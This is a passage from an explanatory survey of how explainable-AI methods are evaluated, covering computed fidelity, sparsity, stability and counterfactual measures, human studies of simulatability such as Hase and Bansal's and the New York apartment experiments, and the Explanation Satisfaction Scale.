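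The two measures can also rank features in opposite orders when the features overlap. Suppose the model is instead f = 0.1 + 0.5 × (the larger of A and C) + 0.3B, with all three features again at 1. Removing A changes nothing because C is still 1, so A has a comprehensiveness of 0, while B has 0.3. But A alone gives an output of 0.6 and B alone only 0.4, so A has the better sufficiency score (0.3 against 0.5, where lower is better). Which feature better explains the output depends on whether "important" means necessary or nearly sufficient. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can give opposite rankings.

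### Remove-and-retrain

One way to deal with strange inputs is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed this test, called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The evaluator blanks out the top-ranked features in all the data, trains a new model of the same design on what remains, and measures how much accuracy falls, with a larger fall counting as a better score. Because the new model was trained on data with blanks, the fall can't be due to the blanks being unfamiliar.

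However, retraining means that the evaluator tests a new model instead of the original. Suppose feature C is an exact copy of A in the data, but the original model uses A and ignores C. A faithful explanation ranks A first. When the evaluator blanks out A, the new model learns to use C and loses no accuracy, so the faithful explanation gets a bad score. ROAR measures how much information about the right answer is in the top features but not in the others, which may differ from how much the original model used the top features. Dembinsky and colleagues add that retraining can change a model in ways the evaluator doesn't control.

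ROAR also requires a lot of computation, because each method needs its own retrained models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people without access to the underlying model cannot use ROAR, and this lack of access is a common reason for using post-hoc explanations.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, step by step, and comparing the new saliency maps with the originals. In another version, they trained the network on random labels, so that it could learn nothing true about the classes. The evaluator measures how similar the two explanations are, for instance by rank correlation, and low similarity is good. Some saliency methods produced much the same map in either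 case, which meant that their maps depended on the image rather than on what the network had learned.

The check can eliminate bad methods but cannot show which of the remaining ones is most faithful. For example, swapping the weights of A and B in the three-feature model changes the right ranking from A, B, C to B, A, C. A method that still gives A, B, C fails the check, but a method that always gives the reverse of the right ranking passes, because its ranking changes from C, B, A to C, A, B.

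### Overlap with a planted answer

Evaluators can also build a case where they know the answer. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, a benchmark for feature attributions, painted patches on images and changed those images' labels, so that a network could get the labels right only by using the patches. A faithful saliency map should then highlight the patch. One common score is the intersection over union:

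overlap = (area both highlighted and planted) ÷ (area either highlighted or planted)

If the patch and the highlighted region each cover 100 pixels and share 60, the score is 60 ÷ 140, or 0.43. A perfect match scores 1.

The weak point of these tests is the assumption that the model uses what the evaluator planted. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that researchers usually infer this from the model's high accuracy, but high accuracy does not guarantee it. Planted answers may also be too easy to find. On one network in M4, three methods scored 1.000, 0.999 and 0.998, against 0.078 for random maps. The test separated real methods from noise but not from each other, and it reveals little about how methods perform on images where the evidence is spread over the whole scene.

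Comparison with a known answer is the largest of Dembinsky and colleagues' groups, with 119 papers. Many of these papers use people's annotations as the answer, so the score measures plausibility, as with the tumour outlines. Even a map that always highlights the centre of the image can do well on some of these tests.

### Size, sparsity and stability

Since a computer can't measure whether a person understands an explanation, researchers use its size as a stand-in. They count the rules in a list, the levels in a decision tree or the features with a score above zero. For attributions in which every feature gets some score, they can measure how concentrated the scores are by their entropy:

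entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| ÷ Σ|φⱼ|

If only one feature has a nonzero score, the entropy is 0. If three features have equal scores, it is 1.10 (using natural logarithms). Scores of 0.55, 0.25 and 0, divided by their sum, give 0.62. Lower entropy means a simpler explanation, but not necessarily an accurate one, since an explanation that names one feature at random also has an entropy of 0.

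These formulas can also miss what makes something look simple. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) tested three complexity measures on saliency maps in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* and found that the measures agreed almost perfectly. All three rated maps with one compact blob as more complex than maps with scattered dots, although the blob maps looked simpler to the researchers. The formulas treat each pixel separately, so a blob of 5,000 neighbouring pixels counts as 5,000 items.

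Stability is a stand-in for reliability. If two payments are nearly identical, their explanations should be too. A common measure searches the neighbourhood of x for the worst case:

instability = largest value of (distance between φ(x) and φ(x′)) ÷ (distance between x and x′)

A lower ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input is better. Suppose an attribution scores each feature by how fast the output rises with it. In the three-feature model, A's score is 0.6 when B is 1 and 0.59 when B is 0.9. The explanation changes by 0.01 when the input changes by 0.1, so the ratio is 0.1.

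A method that gives every payment the same explanation is perfectly stable. A faithful explanation may have to be unstable, because a forest makes its decisions at cut-off points, and a payment one penny over one of them can get a very different score. Some versions of the measure allow for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues treat stability across repeated runs on the same input as a separate property, which LIME can lack because it draws its altered copies at random.

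### The trade-off between fidelity and sparsity

Suppose an evaluator explains the three-feature model with a linear formula that should match it on every combination of 0s and 1s. The table shows the best formula of each length, its average squared error, and that error plus a penalty for each term.

| Terms | Best formula | Error | Error plus 0.01 per term | Error plus 0.02 per term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
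| None | 0.475 | 0.0919 | 0.0919 | 0.0919 |
| A | 0.2 + 0.55A | 0.0163 | 0.0263 | 0.0363 |
| A, B | 0.075 + 0.55A + 0.25B | 0.0006 | 0.0206 | 0.0406 |
| A, B, AB | The model itself | 0 | 0.0300 | 0.0600 |

Every added term reduces the error, so a ranking by fidelity alone would favour copying out the whole model. With a penalty of 0.01, the two-term formula has the lowest total. With a penalty of 0.02, the best explanation mentions only A. The right penalty depends on how much the reader can take in, not on anything in the model.

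LIME also gives up some fidelity for a shorter explanation. In Madsen and colleagues' version, the penalty is a constant times the sum of the absolute weights. This shrinks small weights to exactly zero, which removes those features from the explanation. Anyone comparing two methods by fidelity should therefore check that their explanations are equally long.

### Measures for counterfactual explanations

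A counterfactual explanation proposes an altered input, x′, so the evaluator can check its main claim by running the model. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, define the standard measures:

- Validity is whether the model gives x′ the desired output.
- Sparsity is the number of features that differ between x and x′.
- Proximity is the total size of the changes, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
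- Closeness to the data is the average distance from x′ to its nearest neighbours in the training set.

Lower values are better for the last three. If the shop rejects any payment that the three-feature model scores above 0.5, the payment scored 0.9 needs a counterfactual.

| Change | New output | Valid | Sparsity | Proximity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B to 0 | 0.60 | No | 1 | 1.0 |
| A to 0 | 0.30 | Yes | 1 | 1.0 |
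| A to 0.3 | 0.48 | Yes | 1 | 0.7 |
| A and B to 0 | 0.10 | Yes | 2 | 2.0 |

If A records whether the buyer's device is new, it can only be 0 or 1, so changing it to 0.3 is useless advice even though it looks best. Measuring closeness to the data reveals the problem, because every real payment is at least 0.3 away from this counterfactual. Even a counterfactual that resembles real cases can be impossible to act on, for instance if it requires someone to be younger.

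Validity is worth reporting first because methods often fail to find a counterfactual. The method that Liedeker and colleagues used found one for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms classified as edible or poisonous, 211 of 423 people in an obesity data set and 25 of 60 heart patients. If evaluators compute the other measures only on the successes, a method that fails on hard cases can look better than one that handles them.

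Other measures use a second model. The oracle score multiplies the probability that the original model gives the desired class by the probability that an independently trained model gives it. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.18, which suggests that the counterfactual relies on a quirk of the original model. Liedeker and colleagues also compute completeness, which takes the most important features and measures what share of their total importance belongs to those the counterfactual changes. The importances come from SHAP, so any error in SHAP carries over to the score.

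### How far the measures disagree

Li and colleagues applied five fidelity measures to the same explanations in M4. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. GradCAM builds a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages that sensitivity over noisy copies of the image. In M4 the deletion score is the average fall in the output, so higher is better. The "curve gap" is the difference between the results of deleting the most important pixels first and deleting the least important first. "Consensus" is the similarity between a network's explanation and the average explanation across several networks.

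| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Curve gap (higher) | Consensus (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Planted patch (higher) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.599 | 0.008 | not applicable | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| GradCAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

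Each of the three methods comes first on at least one measure. GradCAM is best on the curve gap and worst on deletion, where it is only slightly better than random scores. The random scores show that deleting pixels in any order ruins the prediction, so most of a method's deletion score does not depend on how it ranks the pixels. The curve gap subtracts this effect.

Across all the networks and methods, the correlations between measures ranged from −0.59 to 0.58. Both extremes represent agreement, because −0.59 is between consensus and infidelity, and lower infidelity is better. Even a correlation of 0.59 means that one measure accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other, though Li and colleagues call these correlations strong. Deletion had almost no correlation with consensus (−0.01) or infidelity (−0.06). The best method also differed between similar networks. Integrated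 Gradients' average score on the five measures was good for the ResNets with 101 and 152 layers but not for the one with 50.

Klein and colleagues ran a larger comparison, LATEC, with 17 methods and 20 measures of fidelity, stability and complexity. They checked whether the measures within each category ranked a given method more consistently than random rankings would. For images, the measures did so in most cases for three methods, including Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose version of SHAP. For four other methods, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases, compared with about 10% expected by chance. A researcher who reports one or two measures for such a method could make it look good or bad by choosing which ones to report. Tomsett and colleagues had found the same problem earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers use several different measures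 and report where the measures disagree.

Disagreement between measures makes it harder to settle disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same output and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They mostly cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. One of the formulas that Krishna and colleagues derived from the interviews is feature agreement:

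feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

The overlaps between LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter in the fraud study are of this kind, with k = 6. Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Agreement between the methods would not have shown that the explanations were correct, since two methods can share the same error.

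Shanklin and colleagues argue that the fidelity measures conflict because they test different claims. An attribution could be read as a prediction of how much the output will change, a claim that the model depends on the top features, or a claim that those features are enough. On this view, evaluators should decide which claim the explanation will be used to convey and choose a measure that tests it.

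Their example is the notice in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among the factors, much as SHAP does. The notice is meant to show applicants where they fell short, which narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't settle it. The official commentary on the rules accepts comparison with the average of either applicants who just passed or all applicants. An applicant could receive different reasons under each, and both sets could be faithful. This account explains the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well, but it is less helpful with strange inputs, where the measure may not even test the claim the evaluator had in mind.

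### How the VXAI review sorts the measures

Dembinsky and colleagues classify the measures by the kind of explanation they suit, by the quality they assess and by how far the evaluator has to intervene. They list seven qualities. Two concern the reader: parsimony (being short) and plausibility. The other five are technical: fidelity, coverage (having an explanation for every case), continuity (similar explanations for similar inputs), consistency (the same explanation on repeated runs) and efficiency. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity directly and 3 more do so in part. The degrees of intervention are as follows:

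| What the evaluator works with | Groups | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The explanation and the input | 13 | Size, proximity |
| The model's outputs or internal activity as well | 13 | Agreement with a surrogate, validity |
| Altered inputs | 7 | Deletion, stability |
| An altered or retrained model | 6 | Randomisation, remove-and-retrain |
| Special data or models with a known answer | 2 | Planted patches |

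The shop could use measures from the first three rows to check the explanations its analysts see. The measures in the last two rows test a method under altered or artificial conditions, so they suit researchers comparing methods in general. Measures that use only the explanation and the input cannot detect an unfaithful explanation.

The review also shows that research is unevenly spread, with 75 papers proposing deletion or related measures, 10 proposing remove-and-retrain and 5 proposing randomising the model's weights. These figures exclude papers that only used a measure. Few measures come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues suggest comparing explanations with random ones. The same kind of comparison reveals the weakness of the deletion score in M4.

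Several toolkits make the measures easy to run. OpenXAI (2022) provides six attribution methods and eleven measures of fidelity, stability and fairness. Quantus, from Hedström and colleagues, has 27 measures for feature attributions, and M4 covers both images and text. Researchers can use these toolkits to run the same measure with the same settings, but they still have to choose the baseline and decide which measures matter.

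### Optimising for the score

Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Methods for producing counterfactuals often search directly for an input that is valid and close to the original. Good proximity scores for these methods show that the search worked, but are not independent evidence that the explanations are good.

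The overlap can be less obvious. LIME scored consistently well on text models in M4, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to LIME removing words and checking how the output changes, as the deletion test does. They note that LIME was also among the best on the other measures, which is better evidence in its favour. DeepFaith, which Shanklin and colleagues mention, goes further by training an explainer on ten fidelity measures at once. Using ten makes it harder for the explainer to exploit the quirks of any one measure, but it can still learn to exploit a flaw that several share, such as a reliance on strange inputs. A fair test would use a different type of measure that was not used in training.

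Developers can also change the model instead of the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model so that different methods explain it in similar ways, with a setting for how much agreement the developer wants. This may produce a model that really is easier to explain, but agreement between the methods is no longer independent evidence that any of them is faithful.

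Madsen and colleagues also describe models built to fool LIME and SHAP, which both work by altering the input. Such a model can discriminate on real cases but not on altered ones, so the explanation does not reveal the discrimination. A lender could use one to hide that it rejects applicants because of their race. A deletion test that used the same kind of altered inputs could then give the false explanation a high fidelity score.

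## Experiments in which people do simplified tasks

Human-grounded experiments can show whether people understand an explanation, which computed measures can't. The participants are usually students or online workers with no prior knowledge of the model.

### What participants do

A forced choice between two explanations has no right answer because it records a preference. Evaluators can set a task that has a right answer by asking people to choose between models instead. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) cites an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The participants, who were not experts in the subject, used explanations of text classifiers' outputs to pick the best classifier.

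In a forward simulation test of the fraud model, the participant would read the details of a payment and predict whether the model will accept or reject it.

The two versions of counterfactual simulation differ in who changes the input. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants changed one attribute of a case so that the AI would predict something else, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) made the change themselves and asked participants to predict the new output. They chose this version because it is easier to run at scale than asking participants to invent changes.

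In intruder detection, the participant sees several items that the model has grouped together and one that the evaluator has added, and tries to identify the added item. Doshi-Velez and Kim count this as a kind of forward simulation, because the participant has to tell the model's real output from a corrupted one.

Finally, the evaluator can test whether people spot the model's errors. The participant sees a case and the model's output, which is sometimes badly wrong, and then gives their own answer. The evaluator measures how far the participant's answer is from the model's when the model is wrong. This task is the closest to the fraud analyst's job, which also involves deciding when to overrule the model.

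### What makes a simulation test fair

An explanation can reveal the answer that participants are asked to predict. Suppose the panel for the payment that scored 560 lists the average score of 400, 70 points for the new device and 90 points for the address. Participants can predict the score by adding these numbers, without understanding how the model works. Hase and Bansal note that LIME explanations often include the predicted probability itself. Three earlier studies tested participants on the same cases that the explanations covered.

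The remedy is to explain one set of cases and test people on another. The evaluator must also withhold the model's outputs during the test, because participants could copy an output they saw before answering and would keep learning from one they saw afterwards. Baer and colleagues, for example, showed the output after each guess during training but not during the test. Showing the explanation during the test is reasonable when it is a set of rules that participants must apply themselves, as in Lage and colleagues' experiments with aliens.

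A simulation test also needs a comparison without explanations. If people predict 70% of a model's outputs correctly after seeing explanations, we can't tell from that score how much the explanations helped. People may have learned how the model behaves from the examples alone, or guessed from common sense. The comparison group should therefore see the same examples and outputs but no explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation study had included this control.

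Common sense is a particular problem when the model is usually right. Hase and Bansal's classifier of film reviews was 81% accurate, so someone who judged every review correctly would match 81% of its outputs without learning anything about the classifier. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases on which the model was right half the time, so that judging every review correctly would score only 50%. They also made participants answer every question. If people can skip questions, they answer only when a rule applies, which makes a method that produces very narrow rules look good.

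Not all later studies have taken these precautions. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two data sets without explanations, then used explanations to predict the model's outputs. Every method was between 80% and 90% accurate on these texts, so a careful reader could have scored that well without the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the stricter design of Hase and Bansal, testing people before and after they see explanations.

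### Statistical fit and human understanding

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, used intruder tests to check whether the topics found by topic models make sense to people. A topic model finds topics in a collection of documents and describes each document as a mixture of them. Each topic is a list of words with probabilities. Researchers had usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words in new documents, and had assumed that the topics would make sense.

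For the word intrusion test, Chang and colleagues took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people quickly find the intruder among "dog", "cat", "horse", "apple", "pig" and "cow". The score, called model precision, is the share of participants who find the intruder. In a topic with the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had placed it in the topic.

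For the topic intrusion test, participants read the title and first few sentences of a document and saw four topics. Three were the document's main topics according to the model, and the fourth was a random topic with a low share. The score compares the share of the real intruder with that of the topic the participant picked:

topic log odds = average of log(share of the real intruder ÷ share of the topic picked)

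A participant who finds the intruder scores 0, the best possible result. If the intruder's share is 1% and the participant picks a topic with a 20% share, the score is log(0.05), or about −3.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. Eight Mechanical Turk workers did each task. The correlated topic model (CTM), which allows some topics to occur together, was generally the best at predicting new text. In five of the six comparisons, it gave the best average rank to the words that occurred. But it did worst on both intruder tests. Models that predicted better tended to have topics that people found less coherent. Chang and colleagues suggest that more fine-grained topics are less useful to people.

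The test may explain part of CTM's poor result. Because CTM's topics are related, the intruding word could come from a topic close to the one shown, which would make it harder to spot. This explanation works less well for topic intrusion, where the intruder was a topic that the model gave little weight in the document.

People need to know ordinary words to do intruder detection, but not how the model works. The task therefore measures whether the model's groupings match concepts people already have. This is the right measure if readers will use the topics to browse a newspaper archive. It is less suitable for a historian who hopes to discover an unfamiliar pattern, because a real but surprising topic would score badly.

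### Size and structure

Lage and colleagues found that new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did, while none of the variations in the rules significantly affected accuracy. Their experiments also show how much the results depend on the question. Participants answered three kinds:

- For simulation, they used the rules to recommend a food or medicine for an alien.
- For verification, they checked whether a given recommendation agreed with the rules.
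- For the counterfactual question, they said whether changing one fact about the alien's situation would change whether the recommendation was right.

In the six experiments, counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and the odds of a correct answer were 18% to 69% of the odds for simulation questions. Lage and colleagues think people answered counterfactual questions by first simulating the system and then working out the effect of the change. Someone who can predict a model's output may therefore still struggle to say what would change it, as they would need to do to advise a rejected loan applicant.

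Participants also rated the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. Each new concept added about 0.2 points and each extra line 0.05, so the ratings broadly followed the response times. This could mean that people know which explanations are hard to use. But Lage and colleagues warn that pay may have influenced the ratings, because Mechanical Turk workers receive a fixed payment and earn less per hour when questions take longer.

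The effects were similar for food and medicine. Of the 21 effects that were significant in at least one of these settings, 19 clearly had the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one setting. This supports the idea that some design rules hold across applications, though the two settings had the same logical structure and differed mainly in wording.

An explanation's length may affect accuracy under other conditions. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study that recruited 600 people, found that accuracy fell slightly as explanations grew longer. In pilot tests for the 2019 version, Lage and colleagues found that people were much less accurate when they had to answer quickly. A fraud analyst with a queue of payments also has to work quickly, so a long panel might cause errors even though long rule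 sets only slowed participants in the main experiments.

### Which explanations help people predict a model

Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two tasks. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The methods were as follows:

- LIME listed five features with their weights.
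- Anchors gave a rule that was enough to produce the output.
- The prototype method showed the most similar known case and the features that made it similar.
- The decision boundary method edited the input step by step until the output changed.
- The composite method combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten took part twice, and after exclusions 39 tests remained, with 2,166 answers. In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, the model's output and an edited version of the case. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output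 and then with one.

The table shows how many percentage points accuracy rose or fell once people had explanations. The text and tabular columns combine results from both tests, and each test's column combines both kinds of data. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

| Method | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test | Rating (text) | Rating (tabular) |
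| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

Of these changes, only those for LIME on tabular data (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. Even these are weak evidence, because each came from a set of ten comparisons, and a simple correction for that would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, which neither result meets. The sample was also small, with margins of error of about 8 to 13 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement of 5 points. It shows that none of the methods had a large, reliable benefit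 in every setting, but it doesn't show that they were useless.

A weakness of the design is that participants saw the same material again along with the explanations, so practice alone could have improved their scores. A separate group that studied everything twice without explanations would have shown how large this effect was. The practice effect was probably small, because some scores hardly changed or fell.

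Hase and Bansal looked at individual answers to see why explanations failed. The model rated this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model rated it negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after people had seen explanations. Anchors had given "bittersweet" as the reason for the positive output, which did not apply to the edited review because it lacked that word. LIME gave tiny weights to the words that changed, so people could not have predicted from those weights that the output would flip. An explanation can describe one output fairly well but give people little help in predicting the next.

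Hase and Bansal could not tell from the ratings which explanations helped. For text, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. They note that this doesn't rule out a link between ratings and accuracy. But the composite explanations were among the highest rated and did not clearly help, so a researcher who had only asked for opinions might have recommended them.

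### Predicting a model and using it well

In the largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also make better use of the model. They ran four experiments with 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers in total. They pre-registered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

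Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants and used a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. For each model, some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the predictions. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of them. Differences between the groups using a model therefore came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

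After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers took two measurements:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess at that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

Whether seeing a model's coefficients helped people predict its output depended on how many there were. As expected, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model predicted it best. People who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model had the highest simulation error, higher even than people who saw no coefficients. This comparison was not pre-registered, but the second experiment, which had 750 participants and used lower prices, gave the same result.

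Being able to predict the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants' estimates deviated from the model's predictions by about the same amount with the transparent two-feature model as with the opaque eight-feature one. The researchers chose the sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller one. Participants with a model made better estimates than those without, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

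The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's predicted price was far too high, with the bathrooms alone adding $1.05 million. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Those who couldn't see them seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was. Even so, their own estimates of the price were more sensible. A researcher who had measured only forward simulation would have picked the presentation that was worse at helping people catch this error.

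The later experiments looked for the cause. In the third, 1,000 new participants estimated all the prices before they knew about the model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Transparency again did not significantly change how much people followed the model. But this time transparency did not stop people from correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

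The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this idea by showing half of them a warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference between these two groups. This suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself.

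The four experiments show that predicting a model, following it when it is right and correcting it when it is wrong are separate abilities, and that an explanation can make people better at predicting a model but worse at correcting it. They don't show that transparency is generally harmful, because they all used one kind of model and one familiar subject. Participants with the two-feature model could also see six features that it ignored, which may have made them think it too crude to follow.

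### Newer studies

Recent work partly confirms these findings, but some of it replaces the participants with language models. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers with and without explanations. For three of the four language models, explanations improved the predictions only slightly. The gains were clearest on a data set with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the true label is hard to guess.

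The language models seem to have relied mostly on what they already knew. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was right on half the test cases. In several data sets, a language model that saw only the task and the names of the classes matched more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. Even if it matched every correct output, it must also have matched more than 40% of the mistakes (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). People may succeed in the same way, because texts that mislead a classifier can mislead a reader too. Balancing the cases keeps people from scoring well just by knowing the right answers, but they can still score well by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

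Hiding the names of the classes created another problem. When the classes were labeled "Class 0" and "Class 1", the best-scoring explanation just named the true class, such as "surgeon". People could use it to tell which class was which, but it didn't help them understand how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including an explanation like this in every test of this kind, so that researchers can see how much of a score comes from this leakage.

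These results are weaker evidence about people than the earlier experiments. *ConSim* (2025), which introduced the test that Poché and colleagues replicated, describes language models as an approximation that does not replace studies with real people.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested people on diagrams of cause and effect rather than on the outputs of an AI model. They gave 240 participants the same facts either as plain text or as a story. In the main analysis, the story multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.55, but the margin of error ran from 0.34 to 7.10, so the story could have helped a lot or made answers worse. A second analysis of the same answers found a significant benefit. The evidence was clearer that the story increased participants' sense of being present in the situation. As with Hase and Bansal's ratings, people's experience of an explanation was a poor guide to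 how much it helped them.

### From a simplified task to a real one

Few jobs involve predicting a model's output. A fraud analyst, for example, already has the score on the screen and needs to know whether to believe it. The apartment experiments show that this difference matters, since the people who predicted the model best were not the best at correcting its mistakes.

Hase and Bansal defend simulation as a sign that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. Simulation is also directly useful in some jobs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers who apply decision rules themselves. They also used simulation to design their own test. They knew that each bathroom added $350,000 to the model's price, so they could foresee that it would overprice a small apartment with three bathrooms. An auditor looking for a model's weak points needs the same ability. Forward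 simulation is therefore a better test of explanations for auditors than of explanations for people who decide on one case after another.

Another objection is that lay participants may do well by using ordinary intuition. Researchers can prevent this by choosing a subject nobody knows, such as the tastes of aliens, but this also removes the knowledge that experts would use at work. A doctor may understand a medical explanation faster than a lay reader, or reject it because it contradicts experience, and neither can happen with an invented disease. Chang and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem when they removed names from their texts because early participants needed too much general knowledge to do the task. Someone reading old newspapers may be looking for those names.

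The main argument for simplified tasks is that they can isolate a cause. When a company introduces explanations at work, the model, the cases and the staff's habits may all change at once. Even a careful trial with professionals may be too small to compare several designs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could keep the predictions the same, vary only the presentation, and then run new experiments to find out why transparency had backfired. This would hardly be possible with 3,800 fraud analysts.

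However, a cause that matters in a simplified task may not matter at work. Experienced analysts may notice a strange payment even on a crowded screen, or they may be so used to the panel that they ignore it. The apartment experiments would not prove that the shop's panel hides errors, but they would give the shop a specific possibility to check. It could add a warning to unusual payments and see whether its analysts overrule more of the model's mistakes.

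## Questionnaires on satisfaction, understanding and trust

Evaluators can also ask people to rate how an explanation seems to them, such as whether it feels clear or makes the model seem trustworthy. These ratings take minutes to collect, and no one has to work out a right answer.

Satisfaction is a measure, not a level of evaluation, because evaluators can collect ratings in both application-grounded and human-grounded studies. Chromik and Schuessler (2020), in *A Taxonomy for Human Subject Evaluation of Black-Box Explanations in XAI*, classify studies by how closely the task resembles real work, and separately by whether they test satisfaction, comprehension or performance. They warn that researchers who test only satisfaction can rarely be sure that participants understand a system as well as they claim.

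### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI*, and Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for explainable AI*, later published the work in a journal. Users fill it in after working with the system. They answer from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) on whether the explanation:

- helps them understand how the system works
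- is satisfying
- has sufficient detail
- seems complete
- tells them how to use the system
- is useful to their goals
- shows them how accurate the system is
- lets them judge when to trust the system and when not to

The answers add up to a score between 8 and 40. A companion checklist has nearly the same questions, but independent researchers answer them by inspecting the explanation.

The validation had two parts. First, 35 people at a research meeting in the field rated each of nine draft items as essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The researchers converted these ratings into a ratio, where 0 means half the raters approved of an item and 1 means all did. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists and 0.43 among people with doctorates, compared with a recommended minimum of 0.50. The researchers considered this reasonably high agreement. They dropped an item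 about irrelevant details because many raters found it confusing.

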